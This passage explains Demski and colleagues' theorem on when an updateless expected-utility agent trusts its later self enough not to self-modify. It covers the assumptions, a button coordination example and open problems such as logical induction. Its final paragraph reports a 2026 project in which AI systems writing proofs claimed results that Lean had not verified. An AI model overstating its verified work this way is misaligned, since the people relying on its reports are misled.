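In the model of Demski and colleagues, an expected-utility agent trusts its later self if it does not strictly prefer to modify that self. The agent follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. It does what it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

In one version of the theory, the agent starts by choosing a policy that specifies its response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on how a policy behaves. Any policy that includes self-modification then has the same value as one that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

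The other version chooses a response to each observation separately, which can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button in each of two rounds. It sees a message identifying the round, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that it chooses red in the other round is above 2/3, red has the higher expected value. It would then have reason to modify itself to choose green in both rounds.

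Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assuming that any policy at least as good overall also looks at least as good one action at a time. Trust follows, but they admit that the assumption does nearly all the work. Their main theorem is closer to the parent's situation, because the agent knows its later self's decision procedure but not the action it will choose. The theorem assumes that:

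- A self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot cause further modifications.
- Forcing a later action is worth as much as learning that the later self will take that action anyway.
- The agent knows that its later self will choose the action with the highest expected utility.
- Different decisions do not create coordination problems like the one with the buttons.
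- The agent expects the result of its later self's choice to be at least as good as the result of the best action it could name now.

The proof then compares forcing a later action with leaving the choice open. Forcing an action is worth at most as much as naming the best one. By the last assumption, leaving the choice to the later self is worth at least that much. So the agent has no reason to interfere.

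The last assumption has the same role as line 2 of the parent's derivation. It lets the agent infer "the choice will be good" from "my later self will choose by this procedure". The assumption concerns expectations, not proofs, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out, but the theorem about trust does not justify it either. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They say it almost violates the principle that a parent should not have to predict its successor.

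The conclusion also does not guarantee that the agent's trust is warranted. The expectations describe what the agent believes, so an agent with false beliefs about valves may trust a later self that shares them. The theorem does not cover an agent that replaces its whole program, because each modification changes only one response. Demski and colleagues expect that this restriction can be relaxed considerably, though perhaps not completely for agents that learn, because an agent never observes all the consequences of a permanent change.

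Another open problem is how an agent could have suitable beliefs about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues' framework for self-referential probabilities is not computable. Logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, lets an agent improve its beliefs as it calculates. But the agent's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so they are a poor basis for a decision theory that relies on what the agent would have wanted at the start.

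*what comes with cheap math*, a 2026 progress report, describes an ongoing project on when one logical inductor can justifiably trust another. AI systems write most of the proofs and check them in Lean. The report describes several cases of large gaps between what the AI had claimed and what Lean had verified. The project's model leaves out updatelessness and self-fulfilling predictions, so it does not yet supply the beliefs that the 2025 theorem assumes.
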